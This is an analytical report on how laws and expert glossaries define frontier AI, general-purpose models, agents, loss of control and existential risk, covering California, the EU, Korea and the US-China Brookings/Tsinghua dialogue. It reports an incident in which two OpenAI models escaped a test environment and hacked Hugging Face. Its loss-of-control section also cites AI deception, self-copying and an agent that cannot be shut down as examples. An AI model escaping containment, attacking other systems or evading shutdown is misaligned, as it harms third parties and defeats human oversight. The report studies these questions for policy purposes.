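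In California, every frontier developer whose model is above the state's threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases the model. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. A large frontier developer must also publish its framework for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models.

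If the developer in the example later uses more than another 5 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning, the total passes 10²⁶ and the model becomes a frontier model under California law. The team planning the upgrade therefore has to keep a running count of operations.

South Korea also uses 10²⁶, according to Schwab and colleagues, but a model must meet all three conditions to fall in the Korean class. The other two are a test of whether the model is state of the art and a test of severity. The example fails the first condition, so it falls outside the class.

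People disagree about how much this costs the developer. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the full European documentation only for European customers, which costs little compared with building the model. They also cite the opposing argument, that companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to safety measures in the model itself, so the code becomes their worldwide standard. The first argument seems right for reports and summaries, but the second seems right for changes made in training, because few companies would want to maintain a separate, less safe version for California.

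Regulators could miss reports of serious accidents. If the example model caused one, the AI Office should receive a report, but California's Office of Emergency Services, which collects such reports in the state, might never get one. If EU officials then told a California official about a "systemic-risk model", the official would find that it belongs to no regulated class in California.

Definitions also differ for models above both thresholds. Schwab and colleagues cite research by Gomez and others, who found that California's terms "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" have no direct counterparts in the EU regime. The developer of such a model would have to judge the same event twice, by different criteria.

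### Amendments in 2026

Both definitions seem to have remained unchanged in 2026. The EU amended the AI Act that year with Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It took effect three days later. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 and added new prohibitions. The Slovenian regulator's summary, AKOS's *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, describes the changes as mainly to deadlines and supervisors' powers. Schwab and colleagues, whose data run to 30 July, after the amendments took effect, still give the Article 3(63) definition and the 10²⁵ threshold.

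Two of the amendments affect companies with general-purpose models. The Commission can no longer give a code of practice general validity, so the most detailed rules bind only the companies that sign the code. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that the AI Office now has sole responsibility for an AI system when the same company, or its corporate group, built both the system and the general-purpose model it is based on.

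In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the accident triggered no duty under California's SB 53 and that OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. In August, OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation.

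The main obstacle was probably SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, not its definition of a frontier model. The law lists four kinds of incident. Two require death or bodily injury. One requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. The last requires a model to deceive its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A hack of another company that hurt nobody doesn't easily fit any of these, however large the model was.

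The legislature's session ended on 31 August. Its prominent AI bills dealt with other matters, such as independent audits, children's chatbots and automated decisions about workers, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026), but a governor's order cannot change a definition in a statute.

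New York and Illinois now have frontier AI laws too, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the Washington research institute AEI. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists the question of which companies such laws should cover among the design choices California still faces as it puts SB 53 into practice.

### Definitions in twenty jurisdictions

Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, but many other governments write rules for the same models. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of nineteen countries and the European Union, none of which hosts a frontier developer. They defined frontier developers using California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The study includes France and Canada because the models of Mistral AI and Cohere are estimated to have used less computation than that.

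Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched statute books, official gazettes and the websites of ministries and regulators, using the same search terms for every jurisdiction. They excluded defense and national security. They included documents that defined general-purpose AI or a recognized subclass, such as generative AI, or whose provisions addressed risks specific to such AI. Mentioning "foundation models" without defining them, or defining only AI in general, was not enough. Outside experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

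The researchers coded each definition for six features: large scale, ability to perform many tasks, training on vast amounts of unlabeled data, use as a foundation for other systems, advanced performance, and potential for high impact. They also recorded the criterion each definition uses to include a system, such as a written description, a numerical threshold, or the kind of content the system produces.

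They found 101 documents and 52 definitions. Of the twenty jurisdictions, all except Peru, South Africa and Switzerland had at least one definition. But 59 of the documents, or 58 percent, regulate general-purpose AI without defining it. Definitions are least common in binding law, where only 5 of 20 documents contain one, compared with nearly half of the non-binding guidance, strategies and proposals.

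The 58 percent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the study includes laws that target a harm such as voice cloning if they expressly cover AI-generated material. A criminal court can apply such a law without knowing whether the software that made the recording was general-purpose. The missing definition matters when a law places a duty on a model's developer, who needs to know whether the model counts as general-purpose. Few of the binding rules outside the EU and Korea apply to developers.

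Most existing definitions describe a model's outputs rather than its capabilities. Of these definitions, 27 define "generative AI" and only 8 define "general-purpose AI". More than two thirds omit the ability to perform many tasks, which separates general-purpose from narrow AI, and 18 include none of the six features listed by Schwab and colleagues. Only the EU's definitions include all six, but Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly circular because they drew their list partly from the AI Act.

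Singapore's framework for generative AI defines models by their output, so it covers any model that generates content. That includes a small tool that writes product descriptions, but would exclude a highly general model that generated no content, such as one that only controlled machines. The EU would probably do the opposite. Singapore's framework is not binding, so for now a company risks little if it misjudges whether the framework applies to it.

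Fifteen of the seventeen jurisdictions with definitions rely on a description, so a company has to judge whether its model fits, and lawyers in two countries can reach different conclusions about the same product. Only the EU and Korea use a numerical threshold and a power to designate particular models. Regulators who want to align their rules can negotiate a threshold, but it is much less clear what they would negotiate when the scope depends on a description.

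Schwab and colleagues judge that tighter definitions usable across borders would do more for convergence than any single new law or guideline. That is plausible for the EU and Korea, which already attach duties to their definitions. It is less convincing for the ten jurisdictions in the study that have no binding rules of their own on general-purpose AI, because no duties there would depend on a better definition.

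### Where a model ends and a system begins

ChatGPT is a system, and the GPT model inside it is one of its parts. The distinction determines who must follow a rule, since duties on a model apply to its developer, while duties on a system can also apply to the company that builds or runs a product with the model. Of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only the EU defines both terms separately in binding law. Eight of the 52 definitions use the word "system" but list the properties of a model.

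In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 documents from governments, standards bodies and other organizations. They found nearly twice as many definitions of systems as of models, and traced much of the confusion between the two terms to successive OECD texts. For today's neural networks, they propose defining the model as the architecture and the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the system as the model plus everything else, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs.

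SB 53 doesn't fit this scheme. It defines an "artificial intelligence model" as "an engineered or machine-based system that varies in its level of autonomy", which is close to the OECD and EU wording for an AI system. If a developer replaces a separate filter that blocks dangerous requests but leaves the parameters alone, only the system has changed by Sun and colleagues' definitions. In California, a lawyer could argue that the model has changed too, which matters because a substantially modified frontier model needs a new transparency report.

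Courts and regulators have already had to deal with the boundary between a model and the product built on it. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the developer of the underlying model because parts they had added led the model to produce the material. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023, partly over the personal data used to train its model, and allowed it back after OpenAI added disclosures. The disclosures changed the service but probably didn't remove any personal data the model had absorbed.

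So a regulator can order a remedy at one layer for a problem at another. A company that builds on someone else's model is left unsure which duties it has taken on. In the EU, the boundary now also affects who supervises the product. The AI Office alone supervises an application that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but this exclusive authority does not extend to a competitor's similar application built on a model licensed from another company.

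### What counts as an agent

An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps and uses tools such as a web browser or a payment service. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compares eleven public and private frameworks and reports that no major treaty or statute defines the term. The AI Act, for instance, treats agents as AI systems with "varying levels of autonomy".

Two European data protection regulators have described agentic AI differently. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, reserves the term for a system that coordinates several smaller agents. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) applies it to a system that combines a large language model with other tools and can plan and act. The ICO's description therefore covers a single shopping assistant that compares prices and pays for groceries, which is only an "AI agent" under the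 Supervisor's description.

Neither description is binding, so the shopping company loses little beyond the time its lawyers spend on two sets of guidance. The regulators could have a bigger problem if each counted incidents with "agentic AI" by its own description. The British total would include single agents and the European one would not, so comparing the totals would not show which market was safer.

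Osmond and Jego think most regulators make a deeper mistake by treating autonomy as a matter of degree. They argue that a system becomes an agent through a change in structure, when software runs a model in a loop and lets it act through tools. This test is useful because an inspector can check for the loop and the tool permissions. But degree still matters, because an agent that needs a person's approval for every payment is less autonomous than one that never needs it. Osmond and Jego's own proposed definition also depends on degree, since it refers to "minimal human intervention".

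Osmond and Jego are more persuasive about the difference between agents and advanced models. An older, smaller model can act as an agent if it has permission to change a database, while the most advanced model is not an agent if it only returns text. A compute threshold therefore cannot identify agents, and it doesn't help when one company publishes a model and another runs it in a loop with access to a live database. Osmond and Jego argue that the AI Act, which divides responsibility between providers and deployers, offers no clear way to decide which company is liable for what the agent then does.

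## Parallel glossaries in the US-China dialogue

American and Chinese experts have published glossaries of AI terms since 2024. The glossaries are not binding, so the experts could leave disagreements unresolved where a legislator would have had to choose one wording. A Brookings team and a team from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) each defined the same list of terms, most of them military. Readers can compare the two texts to find words that mean different things in Washington and Beijing.

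### Why each side wrote its own

Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) is the transcript of a public event in January 2025 at which participants described how their dialogue began. Xiao Qian of CISS recalled that Brookings proposed bilateral talks after a session on AI at a Tsinghua forum in July 2019. The first round took place that October. Chris Meserole, who helped launch the dialogue at Brookings, said that at the time trust was very low, the two countries communicated very little about AI, and people in both capitals had begun to talk of an arms race.

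Early on, each team sent the other memos on how it understood the technology, including how AI systems fail. Meserole considered the memos on failures among the most useful. A country that thinks its rival doesn't understand the dangers has a reason to cut corners on safety itself, and the memos weakened that reason. The memos stayed private, but the published glossaries work much the same way.

The parallel glossaries began as a plan for a joint one. The teams founded a terminology working group at the seventh round. According to Tsinghua CISS, the group first met on 10 August 2023, by video, and the experts discussed a table of contents and agreed to explain their entries to each other. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the 2nd Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023) reports that on 19 September they discussed 25 overlapping entries and planned to release a "joint glossary".

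Five months later, at the ninth round in Munich on 18 February 2024, the teams took up their first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that they compared the definitions their governments' agencies had published rather than seeking "the lowest common denominator".

That was probably the sensible choice for scholars. They cannot amend a Pentagon directive or a Chinese military dictionary, so a compromise wording might have described neither country's practice. It would also have hidden the differences, which Dong Ting, a CISS fellow in the working group, considers the useful part. *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* (Xu, 2025) quotes Dong as saying that the work is about "understanding why we define things differently". Dong also said at the event that the work had a more practical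 benefit, because the experts could still discuss terminology when substantive talks between the two countries became difficult.

Distrust may be another reason. An essay on the website of Tsinghua CISS argues that people gain power by defining terms such as "artificial general intelligence" or "unacceptable risk", because their definition can pass for scientific consensus and then shape what others build. Chinese experts who agree would be wary of a joint definition that began as an American draft.

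In January 2025, after the plan for a joint glossary had been dropped, Xiao was still talking about one, and cited as encouragement the glossary of nuclear terms that five nuclear powers published in 2022. Xu's article in China Daily calls the two teams' parallel glossaries a "shared glossary". The teams don't agree on what an autonomous weapon is, so the phrase is misleading if taken literally.

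Andrew Forrest, whose foundation funds the dialogue, called the two glossaries a "common glossary" and said their publication led to the understanding between Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. The presidents spoke three months after the glossaries came out, but Brookings had reported in April 2024, before either side published, that the experts shared this understanding. Neither glossary has an entry on nuclear decisions.

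### How the teams produce an entry

The teams first agree on a list of terms. Both 2024 glossaries cover the same 26 terms in the same order, under the same five headings, which range from weapons to the relationship between humans and machines. A reader can therefore find the Chinese counterpart of an American entry in the same place in the other text.

Each team then drafts its own entries, mostly from national sources. Brookings (2024) draws on the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, its directive on autonomous weapons, and reports from a standards agency and a national commission on AI. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) uses a dictionary of the Chinese military's terms, a military encyclopedia, national standards, white papers on standardization, and a working paper China submitted to UN talks on autonomous weapons. For "intelligent weapons",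 the Chinese team wrote its own definition from two decades of Chinese scholarship.

The Chinese working group had fourteen members, including two who worked at the National University of Defense Technology, a military university, and two retired senior colonels. So the Chinese entries come partly from people who know how their armed forces use these words, although none of the definitions is official. Brookings likewise warns that official policy will supersede its own definitions.

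The teams exchange and discuss definitions at their meetings. At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, they proposed 20 AI risk terms and each defined nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The nine that Brookings added a month later are catastrophic risk, existential risk, AI controllability, AI governability, intentional escalation, unintentional escalation, strategic stability, dual-use technology and "out of control AI-powered military crisis". The next addition was "loss of control".

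| | Brookings | Tsinghua CISS |
|---|---|---|
| First 26 terms | 30 August 2024 | August 2024 |
| Nine risk terms | 15 March 2025 | 22 March 2025 |
| Loss of control | 20 January 2026 | 20 January 2026 |

Participants in the fourteenth round of the dialogue were still working on "loss of control" three weeks after both sides published their glossary entries for the term, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026).

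With a common list, a team sometimes has to define a term it doesn't use. The Chinese team begins its entry on "chain of command" by explaining that the closest Chinese term is "command relationship", and for "decision point" it offers "decision-making" instead. The American team had the same trouble with "chain of decision". That heading lists six steps, from target identification to task reset, and the Chinese team defines all six. The American team defines four terms from US targeting doctrine, such as "target validation", but doesn't cover how to end or reset a task, and an American officer probably wouldn't recognize the term "task reset".

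The two glossaries can also use the same heading for different subjects. Under "intelligent cluster/swarm systems", Brookings describes groups of robots or vehicles that coordinate their actions. CISS first defines an "artificial intelligence cluster", a set of computing units such as servers, and then defines swarm intelligence as a general idea. The Chinese word 集群 can mean either a cluster of servers or a swarm of drones, so a proposal to limit "intelligent clusters" could reach the wrong ministry. CISS also shortens swarm intelligence to "SI", which the White House now uses for "super intelligence".

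### Artificial intelligence

Both teams took their definitions of artificial intelligence from 2018 documents, written four years before ChatGPT. Brookings uses the Pentagon's definition, "the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". The CISS definition covers "theories, methods, technologies and application systems" that use computers to simulate, extend and expand human intelligence, perceive the environment, acquire knowledge and apply it to get the best results.

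The Chinese definition therefore includes a field of research, while the American one covers only what machines can do. Suppose both countries promised not to pass military AI to armed groups. Read literally, the promise would bar Chinese scientists from sending such a group a theoretical paper. American scientists could still send one, but not a working system.

The American definition is wider in another respect. An old warning program that uses fixed rules to decide whether a radar signal is a missile probably counts as AI under the American definition, because people once needed training to make that judgment. It probably doesn't count under the Chinese one, because it acquires no knowledge. Two governments could both promise to keep AI out of a warning system and still disagree about whether this program may stay. A negotiator who has read both entries would name the decisions that people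 must make instead of relying on the word "AI".

### Autonomous weapons

Brookings uses the definition from a 2023 Pentagon directive, which says an autonomous weapon is one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can override it. The definition describes what the weapon does and leaves open whether anyone should be allowed to use it.

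The Chinese entry doesn't say how to recognize an autonomous weapon. It reproduces part of China's 2022 working paper, which divides such weapons into acceptable ones, to regulate, and unacceptable ones, to prohibit. Under "weapons system", CISS lists five features that an unacceptable weapon should have:

- It carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in the mission.
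- Nobody can stop it once it is active.
- It kills automatically, regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its environment and expands its functions beyond what people predicted.

A weapon apparently has to meet all five conditions to count as unacceptable, and CISS says the list is not exhaustive, so there could be more. A drone that finds and attacks targets by itself but has a working abort button is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but it is not an unacceptable one in the Chinese scheme because somebody can stop it. Few commanders would want a weapon that kills indiscriminately and cannot be turned off, so a ban on the unacceptable class would probably constrain any military very little.

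The two Chinese classes also leave a gap between them. An acceptable weapon must always remain under human control, allow people to intervene at any time and comply with humanitarian law. Suppose a drone cuts its radio link to avoid jamming and then picks its own targets, using fixed software that can tell a tank from an ambulance. It fits neither class, because nobody can intervene, yet it neither learns nor kills indiscriminately, as an unacceptable weapon would. Many of the weapons that worry other governments would probably fall in this gap.

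If a Chinese delegate supports a ban on "unacceptable autonomous weapons", an American negotiator who knows the five features will not mistake this for support for banning autonomous weapons as the Pentagon defines them. The negotiator can then usefully ask about the drone without a radio link. A Chinese negotiator learns that an American who admits to developing autonomous weapons has admitted to much less than the Chinese list would suggest.

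The Chinese entry also explains that Beijing resists a general ban because autonomy can be used for reconnaissance without any role in killing, and because broad restrictions might weaken a country's legitimate defense. The second reason concerns interests, so better wording will not remove it.

### Meaningful human control

At the January 2025 event, Dong used "meaningful human control" as an example of how discussing definitions can reveal different security cultures and perceptions of risk. The two entries for the term differ, though perhaps less than this suggests.

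The American entry has three parts: operators make informed and conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target and the situation to ensure that the attack is lawful; and the weapon's design, its testing and the operators' training make control effective. The Chinese team notes that the phrase "is not an official military term" but a concept scholars developed in their papers. It takes the phrase to mean that humans confirm what the weapon is doing at critical points, such as when verifying the target and just before the strike.

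The two descriptions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same case. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles may have to fire faster than a person can react. If a trained officer who understands the gun switches it on when an attack is likely, this arguably meets the American conditions. It does not meet the Chinese condition, because nobody confirms each shot. An operator who approves every strike with a click, knowing almost nothing about the target, would meet the Chinese description, at least on a literal reading, but not the American one.

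This suggests that a negotiated text on meaningful human control should specify both when a person must approve something and what that person must know, because each side's version leaves out one of these.

The Chinese note about the term's status is also useful, because American readers might otherwise assume that the Chinese military has accepted the term. The American entry should have a similar note but doesn't. Its wording comes from a 2015 think-tank paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, which is cited in a footnote. The Pentagon directive instead uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which Brookings puts under "trustworthy AI".

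In March 2026, Xiao nevertheless called meaningful human control a red line that the international community broadly agrees on. People may well agree on the phrase, partly because it doesn't commit them to confirming each shot or knowing much about each target.

### Loss of control

Brookings defines loss of control as a situation in which humans are "unable to direct or oversee an AI system". The causes it mentions include misalignment (the system pursues goals its developers did not intend) and the system's ability to deceive people, improve itself or copy itself.

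Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) is a bilingual report on the term "loss of control" by Li Qiang, a specialist in military law. Li found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI and so began with the ordinary word, 失控, which means the absence of control. In Li's account, the word covers both a system's failure to follow rules or human intentions and people's loss of the ability to manage it. Either is enough under Li's definition, in which control is lost if the system "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives" or if humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

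The first half of that definition is far broader than anything in the American entry, because it covers an ordinary malfunction that an operator can correct at once. Li also quotes a passage from China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 about losing control of knowledge and capabilities related to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The danger there is that a model absorbs such knowledge from its training data and terrorists then use the model to build weapons. English-speaking experts usually call this misuse, because the model does what its user wants and the danger comes from the user.

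| Event | Loss of control for Brookings? | Loss of control for Tsinghua CISS? |
|---|---|---|
| A fault sends a drone to the wrong town, and its operator calls it back | No | Yes, since the drone did not do what people intended |
| An agent copies itself to other servers, and nobody can shut it down | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot gives a terrorist accurate instructions for a chemical weapon | No | Yes, as loss of control over weapons knowledge |

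These differences would matter on the new incident channel between the two governments. If a Chinese official used Li's definition to report a "loss of control", an American using the Brookings definition would picture a system that nobody could stop, when the message might be about a drone already back at its base. An American official might not report the chatbot at all, or might report it as misuse, and a Chinese counterpart could later see this as concealment. So a negotiator who wants a usable channel should ask that every message state at least what the system did and whether anyone can still stop it.

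The translation can mislead as well. In Chinese, Li's quotation warns of what terrorists could do if people fail to manage this knowledge effectively. The English version reads "without insufficient management", which literally means the opposite. A reader can guess the intended meaning here but might not be able to in an urgent message.

Li's last suggestion is to take two tests of control that international law applies to armed groups and apply them by analogy to AI systems. Under international law, a state can be responsible for an armed group that it controls. A state has "overall control" if it helps to organize, coordinate or plan the group's military actions, besides paying, training or equipping it. "Effective control" requires proof that the state gave direct orders for the actions in question.

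Effective control and overall control would give very different results. Suppose an army builds an autonomous drone, plans its mission and sends it out, and the drone then picks a target that nobody chose. The army has overall control of the drone but may not have effective control of the attack, because nobody ordered that strike. If "control" in the definition meant effective control, every attack by a weapon that selects its own targets could be a loss of control. Hardly any would be if it meant overall control, and an army could be "in control" of a drone it had no means of stopping.

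The analogy is weak because the legal tests determine who is responsible for an act, while an operator in a crisis needs to know whether the machine will follow commands. But negotiators should still note it, because it raises a question that the American entry doesn't address. If a government announces that it has lost control of a system, does it also mean to deny responsibility for what the system does next? Li does not conclude that it does, and it is safest to ask before an accident.

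The word "controllable" could also cause misunderstanding, because CISS and Brookings define controllability differently. CISS's 2024 definition includes the power to suspend or terminate a system. Brookings defined it in 2025 as the ability to understand, regulate and manage a system's decisions and output, and used a separate term, "governability", for the ability to deactivate a system. An American who tells a Chinese colleague that a system is controllable may therefore not mean that it can be switched off, though the colleague could take it that way.

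The American list also includes the "out of control AI-powered military crisis", in which the crisis can be out of control even though the AI works as designed. This happens when governments no longer know which of their own actions will escalate the conflict, or whether the other side is escalating on purpose. A Chinese interpreter would very likely translate this sense of "out of control" as 失控 too.

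### A 20 percent threshold for existential risk

The American entry on existential risk is unusual because it sets numerical thresholds. It covers any event that would permanently harm at least 20 percent of the world's population, or would make at least half of the world's infrastructure or livable environment unusable at once, even temporarily.

Researchers who study existential risk normally use a different definition. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) describes an existential catastrophe as one that "permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential", for example through extinction. Three hypothetical events show how much these definitions differ.

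If an AI-designed virus left 1.7 billion people, about a fifth of humanity, with damaged lungs and the rest of the world recovered, the event would be existential under the Brookings definition. Under the usual definition, it would be a terrible disaster but not an existential one, because humanity's long-term prospects would survive.

Brookings' definition of "existential" would also cover a cyberattack that shut down half of the world's infrastructure for a week before engineers restored it, because the definition does not require permanent damage. Hardly anyone who works on existential risk would call such an attack existential.

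In a final scenario, AI systems permanently take over all important decisions without injuring anyone or damaging any infrastructure. Many researchers would call this existential, because people could never again choose their own future. It meets the American definition only if "harm" includes losing that choice, and the entry doesn't define "harm".

So the American threshold is too low in some cases and misses others entirely, but two governments could check most of it by counting. Its footnote cites a book about American defense planning in the 1960s, when the Pentagon used similar figures to judge how much damage a retaliatory nuclear strike should do to the Soviet Union. Those figures were estimates of how much destruction would deter an enemy, not of how much humanity could survive.

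The American definition of "catastrophic risk" applies the same percentages to a single nation. To meet the population threshold, an event would have to permanently harm 100,000 people in a country of 500,000, or about 280 million in China. California's SB 53 uses the term for harm to more than 50 people. An American negotiator who knows the term from state law and a Chinese negotiator who learned it from the Brookings glossary could therefore have thresholds in mind that differ by millions of people.

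A Chinese reader of the glossary should not assume that American AI researchers use "existential" in this way.

### No entry for AGI

Neither the Brookings glossary nor the 2024 CISS glossary has an entry for AGI, narrow AI or frontier AI, though there are nine entries on unmanned or autonomous systems and platforms. Later additions did not fill this gap, since CISS describes all 20 terms proposed in Munich as risk terms, and the 2026 addition was "loss of control".

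The dialogue's military focus explains most of this. Meserole recalled that it began when deep learning was producing striking results in narrow applications, such as the Go program AlphaGo, and the founders worried about similar systems in weapons. Someone who wants to prevent a drone from starting a war needs to know who can stop the drone, and whether its software is general matters little. Drafting from military dictionaries and directives probably contributed too, since they contain plenty on munitions and little or nothing on AGI.

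The participants do use the missing words, however. At the January 2025 event, Ryan Hass of Brookings said the Chinese members seemed more skeptical about when, or even whether, AGI would arrive. Jacquelyn Schneider, an American member, explained AGI as AI that equals or surpasses human cognitive abilities, and contrasted it with narrow AI such as missile guidance software. Schneider worried that leaders might let such a system decide when to go to war.

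Dong traced the gap partly to philosophy. In Dong's account, Chinese thinkers tend to see intelligence as something that grows through experience and never reaches a final state, which makes them cautious about claims of a "complete AGI". That is a higher bar than Schneider's, since a system could match people at every cognitive task and still have much to learn. Part of the disagreement about dates may therefore have come from different definitions of AGI, but the panelists had no paired glossary entries to check.

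The disagreement went beyond terminology. Lu Chuanying, speaking personally, doubted that the current technical path would lead to AGI under any description. Xiao added that Chinese scientists disagree fiercely among themselves about whether AGI is near. This counts against Dong's appeal to a shared philosophical tradition, which can't explain a dispute among people who share it. Dong's other explanation, that Chinese startups concentrate on products that sell because they have to earn money sooner than American ones, seems stronger.

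Schneider thought it more useful to ask when decision makers will believe that a system is AGI and trust it with large strategic decisions. On that view, AGI belongs in a military glossary because a government may act on a mistaken belief that its rival has handed such decisions to a machine.

AGI has since become harder to avoid as a subject. In September 2026, Xiao noted that the heads of leading laboratories in both countries were talking more openly about preparing for it, naming Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai. The teams could add an entry for AGI without an official source. The Chinese experts had no official source for "meaningful human control" either, so they acknowledged this and wrote down their own understanding of the term.

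## Joint definitions by governments and standards bodies

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams dropped their plan for a joint glossary before either side had published an entry, but the European Union and the United States published theirs. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, whose first edition appeared in May 2023, gives one agreed definition for each of 65 terms. It does not define AGI, although the two sides were allies and drafted in a single language.

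### How the EU and the US agreed on 65 terms

The United States and the European Union founded the Trade and Technology Council in June 2021 to coordinate policy on new technologies. In December 2022 the council presented a roadmap for managing AI risks, and a group of experts began work on shared terms. The second edition of their list of terms names six of the experts. Three came from the American standards institute NIST. The others were an official of the European Commission, a researcher from the think tank CEPS and a member of InTouchAI.EU, an EU-funded project.

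The experts looked for terms that were essential to a risk-based approach to AI and whose definitions would help the two sides cooperate. If lawmakers were still working on a term, the experts moved it to a separate list of "pending" terms. For the rest, they drew up a table of European, American and final definitions, with a source for each.

Some definitions in the European and American columns come from unofficial sources. The European definitions come from the draft AI Act and the EU's data protection law, but also from advisory documents and academic papers. The American column quotes NIST and a national commission on AI, but its definition of "feedback loop" comes from the website of C3.ai, a software vendor. The European column is blank in about a third of the entries, where the experts mostly adopted the American text. Both columns quote the EU's data protection law for "profiling".

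Where the two columns differed, the experts dealt with the difference in several ways:

| Term | European definition | American definition | Agreed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system behaves as expected, even with new inputs | Later estimates stay close to the first one | European |
| Safety | Reducing the risk of accidents in machine learning | Not endangering people, property or the environment under defined conditions | American |
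| Adversarial machine learning | An input designed to make a model fail | Designing algorithms that resist attack, and studying attackers | Both in 2023, only the American sense since 2024 |
| Trustworthy AI | Lawful, ethical and robust | A list of traits such as secure, explainable and fair | Both |

The American wording for reliability seems to come from statistics, where a first estimate of economic growth is reliable if later revisions barely change it. A model that rejected the same qualified job applicant every time would be reliable in that sense. The agreed entry follows the European wording, under which a system is reliable if it "behaves as expected", including on inputs that did not appear in training or testing. An employer who expected the model to recognize qualified applicants would not call it reliable under this definition.

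The agreed definition of safety describes a property of a system, while the European entry described the work of preventing accidents. The European entry limited accidents to unintended harmful behavior, so it would leave out a chatbot that follows a terrorist's instructions. The agreed text can cover that case if the "defined conditions" include malicious users. The European version came from Dario Amodei and other researchers, most of them working in the United States, and the American version came from an international standard, so neither was especially national.

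The entry for trustworthy AI is the clearest example of the experts including two readings of a term without merging them. It gives the European requirement that AI be lawful, ethical and robust, then NIST's list of characteristics, which does not mention the law. A medical AI system sold in Europe could have every characteristic on NIST's list but lack a legally required assessment. It would then meet the American half of the definition but not the European half. The entry doesn't specify whether a system has to meet both, so each side can keep using its own test for the same term.

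That was partly deliberate. The first edition says it does not attempt "complete harmonisation" and accepts that the two legal systems may sometimes need different definitions. But a reader who sees a single entry could easily miss a difference that two parallel entries would have made obvious.

### Public comment and the second edition

The European Commission and NIST invited comments on the 65 terms between 27 October and 24 November 2023 and received 34 contributions. The experts gave most weight to proposals that cited an authoritative source. They compared these with existing definitions and consulted each other on new wording.

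EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council experts published the second edition in April 2024, with 24 amended terms and 13 new ones. Some amendments are clear improvements. The first edition called a neural network "a computer system inspired by living brains", while the second explains that most such networks draw only loosely on biology. Others show that traces of a source are hard to remove. The entry on AI accuracy still refers to the true values that "the statistics" were meant to measure, a phrase left over from an OECD definition unrelated to AI.

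Nobody commented on 24 of the original 65 terms, which the experts took as evidence of an emerging consensus. This evidence is weak because there were only 34 contributions, and respondents to such calls tend to write about the terms that affect their own work. The lack of comments on "scalability", for instance, could just mean that no respondent cared about it.

The public also had no say on the terms most likely to cause trouble, because the experts discarded comments on pending terms. The pending list had 41 entries in 2023, including "artificial general intelligence", "artificial intelligence", "foundation models", "generative artificial intelligence", "incident", "harm" and "risk". The experts did not want to interfere with lawmakers who were still debating these words. As a result, officials could jointly settle only definitions that had little legal importance at the time.

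Four of the 13 new entries came from the pending list: training data, deepfakes, AI systems, and the life cycle of an AI system. Two of these rely on the AI Act, which the European Parliament had approved in March 2024. For at least some terms, therefore, the experts waited for one side's legislature to finish and then adopted its wording.

That method could not produce a definition of AGI, because the AI Act doesn't define the term. The Act does define general-purpose AI models, but the second edition has no entry for them, possibly because the United States had a competing term. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by its size and the security risks it could pose, and the European definition includes neither criterion.

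The finished text covers large language models and chatbots, but it has no entry for narrow AI, general-purpose AI, frontier AI or AGI. Its closest entry to narrow AI is for expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists and are "focused on narrow tasks". The second edition defines a large language model as a language model trained with deep learning on "extremely large" collections of text. This definition describes how developers make the model but does not specify how much it can do.

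### What has happened since 2025

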